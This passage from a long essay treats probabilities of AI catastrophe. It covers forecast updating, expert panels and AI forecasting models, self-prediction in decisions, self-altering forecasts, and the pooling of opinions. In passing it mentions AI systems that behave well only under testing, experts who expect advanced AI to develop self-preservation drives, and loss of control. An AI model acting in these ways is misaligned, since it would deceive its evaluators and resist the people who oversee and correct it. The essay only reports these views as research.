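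Random error makes people's beliefs look more changeable than they are. If each report includes an independent error with variance σ², each step adds an extra 2σ² of movement on average. For someone who reports monthly for ten years, errors with a standard deviation of two percentage points add 120 × 2 × 0.02², or 0.096, which is more than the 0.09 of total movement she should expect. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to AI agents, warns that the test can indicate over-reaction even when an agent is rational.

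### Exceptions

Conservation of expected evidence assumes that a person will later know everything she knows now, plus something more. Forgetting breaks that assumption. If the engineer hears the alarm, moves to 40% and then forgets it, she will return to 10%, and she could foresee this if she knew her memory was bad. Impaired judgment also breaks the assumption. Ulysses knew that the sirens' song would change his opinions, but that gave him no reason to adopt the new ones beforehand.

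New concepts are a different kind of exception, because nobody can average over possibilities she hasn't thought of. The researcher who began to distinguish safe systems from ones that only behave well in tests might suddenly become more worried. Her earlier credences didn't include a probability for that discovery, so the sudden change wouldn't violate the averaging rule.

Other apparent changes occur because the question has changed. If Hubinger repeats ">10% within the next decade" in September 2027, he will be talking about a period that ends in 2037. If the risk were constant, the figure could stay at 10% for years while his credence in extinction by 2036 steadily fell.

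Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, has proposed a more controversial exception for ambiguous evidence, meaning evidence that leaves a person unsure what it is rational to think. *Contra Kevin Dorst’s Rational Polarization* quotes his main example and argues against it. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows Haley a string of letters with gaps, such as P_A_ET. The gaps can be filled to make a word (here "planet") if the coin landed heads, but not if it landed tails. She has seven seconds to look for a word, and when there is one, she finds it half the time.

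If she finds a word, she should be certain of heads. If she doesn't, the standard calculation gives heads 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. Her expected credence is then 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3, which is 1/2, as conservation requires. Dorst thinks that when there is a word she has missed, the string contains subtle hints of it, and she should rise to 2/3, though she can't be sure that the hints are there. Her expected credence becomes

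1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 58%.

She could therefore rationally expect to become more confident of heads.

The critic replies that Haley either notices something word-like or she doesn't. If she has a prior probability for each thing she might notice, the ambiguity and the drift both disappear. A commenter adds that she could lose money, because she would sell a ticket that pays a dollar on heads for 50 cents now and expects to sell the matching ticket on tails for an average of 42 cents later. A buyer could therefore expect to pay 92 cents for a guaranteed dollar.

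The reply is convincing for a reasoner who can list her possible observations in advance. People who read long arguments about AI can't do that, and they can recognise a flaw more easily than they can judge what to conclude from finding none. Their probabilities may drift predictably even if they can't say which step was wrong. Dorst's case is therefore better as a description of human limits than as a reason to accept the drift.

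A group's average or median need not follow the rule. If five members of a panel say 1% and five say 20%, the average is 10.5%. If three of the members at 1% leave, it rises to 14.6%, though nobody has changed their mind. A median can be expected to change even when the membership is fixed and every member is an ideal reasoner. Suppose three people are at 10%, and each has an independent 20% chance of moving to 50% and will otherwise move to zero. The median will be zero unless at least two of them rise, so its expected value is only 5.2%.

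### A panel asked twice

We can apply this to real forecasts about AI from the expert panel LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports panelists' answers to the same question in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. They gave probabilities for how important AI will be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

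The institute compared only people who answered both times, so changes in who answered can't explain the results. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters, 74% gave a second answer within one level of their first, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one level.

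The panelists all saw the same nine months of AI progress, so their changes are closer to one surprise than to 264 separate ones. The average rise therefore doesn't prove that they reasoned badly in 2025. It also doesn't prove that the experts were right all along, although the superforecasters ended up with almost the same probability the experts had started with.

The movement test needs adjusting because these answers are expected levels, not probabilities. For an expected value, Augenblick and Rabin show that average squared movement should equal the average fall in variance. At least 26% of the panelists moved by more than one level, so the average squared change was above 0.26. If a typical panelist's forecast had a variance of 1 in 2025 (an invented figure), more than a quarter of the movement expected by 2040 happened in the first nine months. That would be reasonable if the panelists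 had also become much more certain, which the institute could check from the probabilities they gave.

But much of this movement could be noise. If nobody had changed their mind, and each answer contained a random error with a standard deviation of 0.6 levels, about a quarter of the panelists would still appear to move by more than one level. Asking some panelists the same question twice within a few weeks would show how large the error is.

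Two rounds also can't show whether the rise was foreseeable. To find out, the institute would have to ask panelists what answer they expect, on average, to give next year. A panelist who puts the chance of extinction at 10% today and expects to put it at 15% in a year, for the same deadline, should either raise the first figure or explain why she doesn't trust the second.

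## Probabilities of outcomes that depend on our own choices

A forecaster usually changes her estimate because she learns something, but the head of an AI laboratory can also change hers by making a decision. Suppose her laboratory is about to train a much more capable system, and the risk of catastrophe is 30% if it goes ahead and 5% if it pauses for more safety work. The laboratory head, a legislator considering a bill that would force a pause, and a bystander with no influence all accept these figures and put the overall risk at 20%.

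If q is the probability of a pause, then

0.05q + 0.30(1 − q) = 0.20,

so q is 40%. For the bystander, this is an ordinary forecast of what other people will do. The legislator's 40% includes a forecast of her own vote. The laboratory head's 40% is mostly a forecast of herself, and it's odd for her to report it as a fact about the world when she could pause tomorrow and bring the risk down to 5%.

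### Predicting one's own decision

Some philosophers think the laboratory head can't have a credence in pausing while she is still deciding. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of this view. On the weak thesis, she can't give any option she is choosing among a probability of 0% or 100%. On the strong thesis, she can't give the options any probabilities. Its main defenders are Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, whose slogan was that deliberation "crowds out" prediction. Other people can still forecast her choice, and Levi thought she could forecast the choices she will face next year.

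Spohn's argument assumes that the bets a person accepts reveal her credences. Suppose going ahead is worth $4 million more to the laboratory head than pausing. If she is offered a bet that costs $10 million and returns $15 million if she pauses, she can take it, pause and gain $5 million, which is more than the $4 million she gives up by pausing. If the bet instead costs $4 million and returns $6 million, she would gain only $2 million by pausing, so she refuses it. Both bets cost two-thirds of the prize, so a person with a fixed credence should treat them alike. Spohn concluded that no betting odds correspond to her credence that she will pause, and that she therefore has no such credence.

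Rabinowicz objects that this assumes she is certain to pause once she has taken the bet. If she had any doubt, she might refuse even the first bet for fear of losing $10 million. But if she can be certain of her own choice, the weak thesis is false, and Spohn surely didn't mean to reject it. The argument doesn't need certainty if the offer of a bet makes a pause more likely, because the bet then changes the credence it is supposed to measure. But a bet on what she will do next year would have the same effect, so this version of the argument would also rule out the forecasts that Levi allowed.

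Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, thinks it is a mistake to equate credences with betting odds. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for falling asleep, he would probably lie awake worrying. The bet would interfere with the event, but that doesn't show he had no credence beforehand.

Levi also argued that if a rational person is certain she will choose rationally, she must rule out every inferior option in advance. Only the best options would then be open to her, and the rules of rational choice would have nothing left to exclude. Hájek replies that rational people can doubt their own rationality. Even someone who is certain she will choose the best option may need time to work out which one it is, and until then she can be unsure what she will do.

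Supporters of the thesis also argue that a person who is deciding has no evidence about what she will choose. James Joyce argued in 2002 that her intentions give her evidence that nobody else has. As Hájek puts it, she gets to "make the news" and hears it first. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) defends a different view, on which a decision is itself a view of the future, and people reach it from their reasons for acting without first estimating what they are likely to do. They may rely on their own agency in this way until something shows that they can't. For example, if a laboratory head has twice resolved to pause and then gone ahead both times, her record shows that she can't rely on her resolve alone, and she should probably consult that record when estimating whether she will pause.

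The dispute is partly about what "credence" means. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that the thesis holds in a model that follows Ramsey in defining credences by how people act, but fails in a trivial extension of that model. Hájek's case is convincing if a credence is just a degree of confidence, since a person can clearly be unsure what she will decide.

But these replies don't refute Spohn's other point, that to choose well, the laboratory head should compare the 5% risk if she pauses with the 30% risk if she doesn't, and she doesn't need her 40% credence in pausing to do that. Some theories do give such credences a role. In Brian Skyrms' model of deliberation, a person starts with a credence in each option and repeatedly raises her credence in those that look better than her present state of indecision. If the laboratory head's credence in pausing rises from 40%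 to nearly 100%, her estimate of the risk falls from 20% to about 5%, although she has learned nothing new about AI.

### When many people decide

The strong thesis also affects credences in anything that depends on the choice. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, where his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence in going, he can't have one in her worrying either. Similarly, the laboratory head could not put the risk at 20%, because that figure implies a 40% credence in pausing. She could say only that the risk is between 5% and 30%. Hájek counts this effect on other credences against the thesis.

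The problem is much smaller for the legislator. If her vote has a 1% chance of deciding whether the bill passes, and a pause cuts the risk by 25 percentage points, her vote changes the risk by 0.25 percentage points. She can treat the rest as a forecast of other people's behaviour. But every other legislator can reason the same way. Each may then report a risk of about 20% that seems beyond her control, although together they can lower it to 5% by passing the bill.

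In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Michael Nielsen, a scientist who takes the danger seriously, called the concept of p(doom) "badly misleading" because what happens to humanity depends on choices that people can still make. He grew frustrated with it after repeatedly hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as if their own choices could not change the outcome. He called it a "conceptual hazard", a concept that can lead people into mistakes simply because they use it.

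The 20% in the example is an average of the risk with a pause and the risk without one, so it doesn't require fatalism. The two risks could differ greatly or only slightly. If a pause would lower the risk only from 20.4% to 19.4%, and the probability of a pause was again 40%, the average would still be 20%, and fatalism about the pause would be nearly correct. Someone who hears only "20%" can't tell how much difference the speaker thinks a pause would make.

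*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) argues against the idea that technology develops along a nearly inevitable path. Nielsen writes that almost all possible technologies will never be invented, so it matters which ideas and institutions guide the search. This is a good reason to think that humanity's choices matter in the long run, but a weaker reason to think that one laboratory's pause would matter, since a rival might train the same system a few months later.

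Nielsen's "we" also covers people who can't control one another. A company's board can make a decision and act on it, but humanity has hardly any procedure for doing so. A bystander can therefore forecast what governments and companies will do without making the mistake Nielsen describes, but the laboratory head makes it if she treats her own 40% as a reason not to pause.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

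Publishing a forecast can change what people choose. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this makes accurate economic forecasting impossible, because people react to any forecast with enough authority. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) and a paper by Herbert Simon from the same year showed that a forecast can be accurate even when people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani considered price forecasts, while Simon considered election forecasts that lead voters to back the expected winner or the underdog.

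Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the result with a response function R, where R(r) is what happens if someone announces r. An accurate public forecast is one for which

R(r) = r.

Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 40% if a trusted institute announced a risk of zero, and that each percentage point it announces leads governments to take precautions that cut the risk by half a point. If the institute announces a risk r, the resulting risk is then R(r) = 0.4 − 0.5r. Announcing 40% lowers the risk to 20%, while announcing 20% results in a risk of 30%. The announced risk equals the resulting risk only when r = 0.4/1.5, or about 27%.

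The institute could find this number by trial and error if governments adjusted their precautions after each announcement. It would announce 40%, then 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and each error would be half the previous one.

Such a number always exists if R is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the announcement never makes the risk jump. The difference R(r) − r can't be negative at r = 0, because no risk is below 0, and it can't be positive at r = 1, because no risk is above 1. Since the difference is also continuous, it must equal zero for some r from 0 to 1, and announcing that r gives an accurate forecast.

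If the risk does not vary continuously with the announced figure, there may be no accurate figure to announce. Suppose that announcing 20% or more triggers a pause that cuts the risk to 5%, and that announcing any lower figure leaves the risk at 30%. Only 5% or 30% could then be accurate, but announcing 5% leaves the risk at 30%, and announcing 30% cuts it to 5%. In this case the institute cannot publish an accurate figure even if it knows exactly how everyone will react, though it can record one privately once it has decided what to publish.

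Uncertainty about the trigger can make a consistent answer possible again. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 15% and 25%, an announcement of about 19.3% has a 43% chance of triggering the pause, which makes the overall risk 19.3%. But trial and error would no longer find this number. An institute that started at 30% and kept changing its announcement to match the resulting risk would alternate between 30% and 5% forever.

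Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that calibrated forecasts don't require continuity if forecasters choose their announcements partly at random. In the example with a threshold of exactly 20%, the institute could announce 19.9% with a probability of 60% and 20.1% with a probability of 40%. The average risk would be 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5%, or 20%, almost exactly the average announcement. But this calibration holds over many draws, and the institute makes only one announcement about extinction. If it announced 19.9%, the figure would be about 10 percentage points too low, and if it announced 20.1%, about 15 points too high. Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can be perfectly calibrated while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

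Even when a consistent figure exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster has to know how far people will believe the forecast. If governments respond only half as strongly as the institute expects, the consistent announcement in the first example is 32% instead of 27%. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

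There can also be several forecasts that would each prove accurate if believed. Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding a busy road, from people who do the same, such as customers in a bank run. Suppose every laboratory will pause only if it expects the others to. If they all trust a forecast of a 5% chance of catastrophe and conclude that a pause is coming, they pause and the forecast is accurate. If they instead trust a forecast of 30% and conclude that nobody will pause, nobody does, and that forecast is accurate too. The fatalism Nielsen complained of could be self-fulfilling in this way.

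Proper scoring rules, which normally reward honesty, can stop doing so when the forecast affects the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that, under fairly mild assumptions, the announcement with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. In the example where R(r) = 0.4 − 0.5r, the expected Brier penalty is

(r − R(r))² + R(r)(1 − R(r)) = 2r² − 1.3r + 0.4.

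The forecaster's expected penalty is lowest when she announces 32.5%, not 27%. Announcing 32.5% lowers the risk to about 24%, so her exaggeration makes people safer. She accepts some inaccuracy because the outcome has become easier to predict. If people responded differently to her forecast, she could improve her score by making a catastrophe nearly certain.

### What a policy goes with and what it causes

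A legislator considering a pause needs more than the overall risk. At least three forecasts might interest her:

- An **unconditional forecast** gives the probability of catastrophe, whatever governments do.
- A **conditional forecast** gives its probability if they adopt the pause.
- A **causal forecast** gives the probability that would result from making them adopt it.

The last two can differ sharply if governments adopt the policy mainly when things already look bad. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI development enters a dangerous period. If it does, there is an 80% chance that governments will pause, and a pause will cut the risk from 60% to 30%. If it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that they will pause, and a pause will cut the risk from 4% to 2%. The pause halves the risk in both cases, but the forecasts look like this:

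| Forecast of catastrophe | With a pause | Without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 24.4% | 15.2% |
| Causal | 16% | 32% |

The unconditional forecast is 19.8%. In the conditional forecasts, the pause seems to make catastrophe more likely, because 80% of pauses happen in dangerous periods. The causal forecasts instead give each kind of period its original 50% weight:

risk if governments have to pause = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2% = 16%.

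If governments decided by lottery whether to pause, the two kinds of forecast would agree.

A bystander who hears that governments have paused learns that the period is more likely to be dangerous, and should therefore raise her estimate of the risk from about 20% to 24%. An official who already knows that the period is dangerous should become less worried, because the risk is 30% with the pause and would have been 60% without it.

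Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of voters who choose the Democrats because the economy is already bad. If it stays bad, a Democratic victory will predict a bad economy without causing one. A prediction market can take bets on how the economy will fare if the Democrats win, and refund them if the Democrats lose. But it can't settle bets on whether a Democratic victory causes a bad economy, because nobody will observe how the economy would have fared under the other party.

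Scott Alexander, who spoke to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, also discusses whether AI forecasters could do better. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They suggested that an AI could build a causal forecast from many conditional forecasts by holding other circumstances fixed and changing only the policy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to forecast but feasible for an AI. At least one company already tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

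The method depends on including the right circumstances. If a forecaster in the example above left out whether the period was dangerous, she could include many other details and still conclude that pauses cause catastrophes.

### Replaying a game

Testing a causal forecast requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. In November 2026, Alexander reported that the Forecasting Research Institute was using Freeciv to address this problem. Freeciv is a free version of *Civilization*, a strategy game in which players build rival societies. Researchers can save a game, play on from that position many times and count how often each outcome occurs. They can then return to the save, change only one thing and repeat the process, which measures the effect of that change directly.

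For example, they could compare 1,000 continuations in which a country signs a peace treaty with 1,000 in which it doesn't. If the country's capital falls in 20% of one set, the margin of error on that figure (one standard deviation) is about 1.3 percentage points. They could then score an AI's forecast of the treaty's effect, even though in any single game the country either signs or doesn't.

The game avoids several difficulties that extinction forecasts face. Unlike the real world in 2026, it has a saved file that fixes the starting position, so nobody has to argue about which cases are similar enough to count.

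Alexander acknowledges that the real world is harder to forecast than the game, but he thinks it isn't obvious that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to conditional to causal questions differs between the two, so the game could at least provide preliminary data. The drop is plausibly similar where it comes from errors of reasoning. An AI that regularly confuses what a treaty causes in Freeciv with what usually accompanies it will probably make the same mistake about AI policy. Success in the game would be less informative, because the game's rules list everything that can affect the outcome, whereas nobody has a complete list of what could cause or prevent an AI catastrophe.

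Researchers could also use replays to study self-altering forecasts. They could show the players a different forecast before each continuation, estimate the response function R for that position, and check whether R has a fixed point. An institute that publishes a probability of human extinction can observe how governments react to that number, but not how they would have reacted to a different one.

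## What an average of many people's probabilities represents

Many published probabilities of AI catastrophe are pooled, meaning that a research team asked many people and combined their answers by a formula. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean answer was 14.4% and the median was 5%, so the same answers could support a headline of about one in seven or one in twenty.

### Three pooling rules

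Linear pooling takes a weighted average. If n people give an event the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and their weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1, the pooled probability is

p = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ.

With equal weights, this is the ordinary mean. Logarithmic pooling multiplies instead of adding. For one yes-or-no event, it takes the geometric mean of the odds:

p/(1 − p) = [p₁/(1 − p₁)]^w₁ × … × [pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]^wₙ.

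The third common choice is the median, the middle answer when all the answers are in order.

Suppose three people put the probability of catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 90%. The mean is 33.7% and the median is 10%. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of their odds, which are 1/99, 1/9 and 9. These multiply to 1/99, and the cube root of that is about 0.216, so the pooled probability is 0.216/1.216, or 17.8%. The table shows what happens if one of the outer answers becomes more extreme.

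| Answers | Mean | Logarithmic pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10%, 90% | 33.7% | 17.8% | 10% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 90% | 33.3% | 4.4% | 10% |
| 1%, 10%, 99.99% | 37.0% | 69.1% | 10% |

Answers of 1% and 0.01% have nearly the same effect on the mean but very different effects on the logarithmic pool. A single answer of 0% would make the logarithmic pool zero regardless of the other answers, which makes it hard to use in a large survey. The median doesn't depend on how far the outer answers are from the middle.

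### Conditions that conflict

It seems that the order of pooling and updating shouldn't matter when everyone receives the same evidence. Suppose the three forecasters hear an alarm that they all think is six times as likely to sound if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. By Bayes' theorem they move to 5.7%, 40% and 98.2%. The mean of these is 48%, but updating the original mean of 33.7% gives 75%. The logarithmic pool is 56% in either order, because multiplying everyone's odds by six also multiplies their geometric mean by six. The median is 40% in either order.

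Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, explain how this could matter in court. Suppose a company is liable for a harm if its board's credence in that harm was above 50%. If the three forecasters were the board, the company would be liable if the court pooled their credences before updating them, but not if it updated them first.

Elkin and Pettigrew also give a reason not to insist on this condition. In their example, two equally expert racegoers disagree about whether a horse called Sugar won yesterday. When they learn that she did, the one who expected it has the better record, and arguably deserves more weight about today's race. Howard Raiffa showed in 1968 that updating the mean has this effect. Each person's new weight is proportional to their old weight times the probability they gave to the evidence. If the alarm sounds in 60% of cases with a catastrophe and 10% of cases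 without one, the forecaster at 90% gave the alarm a probability of 55%, and the forecaster at 1% gave it 10.5%. Their weights change from a third each to 68% and 13%. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) likewise argues that the condition isn't appealing when people start from different prior probabilities, as people who disagree about AI usually do.

A pooling method should also give the same probability of catastrophe whether people's probabilities are pooled for catastrophe as a whole or for each type and then added. The mean does this, but the logarithmic pool doesn't. Suppose two people both give AI catastrophe 20%. One divides this into 19% for extinction and 1% for a milder catastrophe, and the other does the reverse. The geometric means of their probabilities are 4.4% for extinction, 4.4% for a milder catastrophe and 80% for neither. These add up to 88.7%, so the logarithmic pool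 scales them up to total 100%. The pooled probability of catastrophe is then 9.8%, about half of what both people gave it.

Medians can be just as inconsistent. Suppose three people give 20%, 1% and 1% to a catastrophe from misuse of AI, and 1%, 20% and 1% to a catastrophe from loss of control. The median for each is 1%. If the two can't both happen, the three people give 21%, 21% and 2% to a catastrophe of either kind, so the median for that is 21%, although the two separate medians add up to 2%.

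People who agree that two events are unrelated might also want the pooled probabilities to reflect this. Suppose one forecaster gives 10% to a war over Taiwan and 10% to a breakthrough in alignment, another gives 50% to each, and both consider the events independent. The first then gives 1% to both events happening, and the second gives 25%. Averaging their probabilities gives 30% for each event and 13% for both, so learning of a breakthrough would raise the pooled probability of war from 30% to 43%, even though neither forecaster thinks the two are connected.

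The logarithmic pool gives 25% for each event and 6.25% for both, which keeps them independent. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) proves that it preserves independence whenever each person's probability for every combination of outcomes is the product of their probabilities for the individual outcomes. But Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, note that no linear or logarithmic pool preserves every judgment of independence unless one person has all the weight. They also doubt that a pool should, since two events can be independent in everyone's opinion by accident. They think it more plausible to preserve only the independence that comes from the causal relations between events.

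If there are at least three possible outcomes, such as extinction, a milder catastrophe and neither, no pooling rule can preserve unanimous opinions, make the pooled probability of each event depend only on people's probabilities for that event, always agree with updating on shared evidence, and avoid giving one person complete control. Janos Aczél and Carl Wagner proved in 1980, and Kevin McConway in 1981, that only linear pooling meets the first two conditions. Albert Madansky had shown in 1964 that linear pooling always agrees with updating on shared evidence only if one person has all the weight.

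Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain technical conditions, only logarithmic pooling gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after their probabilities are combined. Asking for yes-or-no verdicts instead of probabilities doesn't help, because Dietrich and List show that similar conditions then lead to dictatorship, in which one person's verdicts always determine the group's.

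One response is to stop expecting a pool to behave like a person's beliefs. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) attributes this view to Dennis Lindley and to Christian Genest and James Zidek, whose review *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986) covers many of the pooling rules. This is a good defence of a figure that only summarises a survey, but it is less helpful to a government that plans to act on the figure and revise it as evidence arrives. Elkin and Pettigrew find that one approach, keeping the whole set of people's probabilities without combining them, meets all of their conditions.

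### Treating opinions as evidence

In 1974 Peter Morris proposed a different approach. The person pooling the answers treats each expert's answer as data, like an instrument reading, and uses Bayes' theorem to update on the whole set.

Combining experts' evidence can produce a probability outside the range of their answers. Suppose three experts began at 1%, and each then found private evidence that raised the estimate to 10%. Each expert's odds rose from 1/99 to 1/9, so each piece of evidence multiplied them by 11. If the pieces are independent, both when a catastrophe is coming and when it isn't, together they multiply the original odds by 11³, or 1,331. The probability is then 93%, although the mean, the logarithmic pool and the median of the three answers are all 10%.

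If the three experts had instead read the same report, there would be only one piece of evidence, and the right answer would be 10%. If they had begun at 50% and each found independent evidence that lowered the estimate to 10%, the right answer would be about 0.14%. Three estimates of 10% can therefore support a combined probability of 0.14%, 10% or 93%, depending on where the experts started and how much of their evidence they share.

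Dietrich and List make the same point about a panel of climate experts who all give 90%, each based on different private information. Keeping the group's probability at 90% would be a mistake, because together the experts know more than any one of them does. If they all have the same information, this reason for going above 90% doesn't apply.

The Bayesian approach is hard to use. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) calls it natural but computationally intractable in full generality. It also requires knowing how likely every possible set of answers would be if a catastrophe were coming and if it were not, and Dietrich and List see no clear way for a group to obtain or agree on these probabilities.

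People who forecast AI catastrophe share much of their evidence, since they read many of the same papers and test many of the same models. Employees of AI companies also know things that outsiders don't. This mix of shared and private evidence suggests that the pooled figure should be somewhat more extreme than the average, but whether that means higher or lower depends on the probabilities people started with, which surveys rarely record. People may also have already adjusted for one another's opinions. Hinton's 10 to 20%, for example, accounts for other people's views, so averaging it with their figures would count their opinions twice.

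### Three published aggregates

The research group AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Only some of them were asked the question behind the 14.4% mean and 5% median, which was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. At least half of those respondents gave 5% or less, so the upper half must have averaged at least 23.8%.

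Other respondents received the same question without a deadline, and their median was also 5%. A third group considered only disasters caused by people's inability to control AI, which is a narrower event, but their median was 10%. One person who gave both answers would break the axioms of probability. Different people answered the two questions, but with samples this large, the higher median is more likely to be due to the wording than to the third group being more worried.

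In the ninth wave of the expert panel LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, experts estimated the probability of a different event, that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. They also gave estimates assuming slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and assuming rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

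In September 2026 the same institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which AI models forecast a similar event. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), it runs weekly, and each model does its own research online and gives a short rationale. The table compares AIRO's first published figures with the medians for LEAP's experts.

| By | Experts, slow progress | Experts, no assumption | Experts, rapid progress | AIRO |
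|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 12.3% |

The experts' medians can't be assumed to be the beliefs of one person. Suppose that progress could only be slow or rapid. A person whose estimate for 2030 was 1% given rapid progress, 0.08% given slow progress and 0.3% overall would have to give rapid progress a probability of 24%, because 0.24 × 1% + 0.76 × 0.08% is about 0.3%. The figures for 2050 imply 25%, but those for 2100 imply 38%. One person would have to give the same answer each time, because all three are probabilities of rapid progress by 2030. The difference could arise because LEAP also has a middle scenario, or because the median answer to each question may come from a different expert.

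The choice of event affects the estimate even more than the choice of scenario. The same experts gave a median probability of 62% that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, compared with 2% for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

For AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the unweighted median of forecasts from four models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. For 2050, the median was 6%, and the forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the middle two forecasts add up to 12%, and since neither can be above 7.5%, neither can be below 4.5%. Three of the four forecasts were therefore between 4.5% and 7.5%, and the mean of all four was 5.25%.

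This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. OpenAI made two of the models and Anthropic made the other two, and all four probably learned from much of the same text. They can also find the same human forecasts online. If their training gave them a shared bias, the median would have it too, and it would not show up in the range from 1.5% to 7.5%.

Each of these aggregates combines answers to a fixed question. The post that launched AIRO compared the experts' 0.3% with Amodei's 25%, and described his figure as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades, although he had specified neither extinction nor a date. An average of such figures from public statements would not be the probability of any particular event. Pettigrew (2022) considers how to pool probabilities from people who assign them to different sets of claims, argues that four existing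 proposals fail, and offers his own. But using any such method requires knowing which claims people's numbers are about, and many p(doom) figures don't make that clear.

### An average that describes nobody

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, whose beliefs fell into two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a tool that humans can control and switch off, while people in the other expect advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. Field asked them to rate their agreement with various statements from 1 to 5, but did not ask for probabilities.

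The experts' average response to the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated was 3.13, close to the neutral value of 3, but 43% of them agreed with it. The average was 1.57 among safety researchers and 3.57 among people in industry, so "neutral" describes neither group well.

The overall average also depends on who answered. Safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme. Academics averaged 3.27, and a sample split evenly between them and safety researchers would have averaged 2.42. Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the safety literature, which might justify giving them less weight. But the correlation between knowing one of that literature's central concepts and rejecting the statement was only 0.23, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read it.

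An average of probabilities can hide a division in the same way. AI Impacts found a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4% in its 2023 survey of researchers. Those would also be the median and mean if 70% of the researchers had answered 5% and the other 30% had answered just over 36%, yet nobody's answer would have been within nine percentage points of the mean. These answers are invented, but they show that the published figures are compatible with a sharply divided profession.

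Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes a smaller project to study such a division, for which the institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts because they disagreed. The concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. With equal weights, the mean is about 10% and the logarithmic pool is 1.7%. The mean is about 80 times the sceptical group's figure, while the logarithmic pool is less than a tenth of the concerned group's.

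### Uses of a pooled figure

Newspapers often report a survey's median as what AI researchers believe. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert, whose view Elkin and Pettigrew discuss, thinks a group has a belief of its own only if its members jointly commit to believing something as a body. The board of an AI company might do this when it adopts a risk estimate before releasing a model. But researchers who fill in a survey separately don't commit themselves to the result, and most of them may never see it.

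A pooled figure can also be an estimate of a chance, or of how strongly the evidence supports a catastrophe. There is a good mathematical reason to prefer the mean to the answer of a randomly chosen person. If each person's error is the squared distance from the truth, then

error of the mean = average error of the individuals − variance of their answers.

For answers of 1%, 10% and 90%, the average Brier penalty of the three people is 0.27 if there is no catastrophe and 0.60 if there is one. The penalty for the mean is 0.11 or 0.44, which is lower in either case by 0.16, the variance of the answers. This doesn't show that the mean is close to the truth or better than the other pooling rules. The logarithmic pool and the median both score better than the mean if there is no catastrophe and worse if there is one.

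By the law of total probability, the mean is also the right credence for someone who thinks exactly one of the three people has the correct probability and has no idea which. Averaging on this basis is reasonable if the three hold rival theories of AI development, but less reasonable if each has only part of the evidence.

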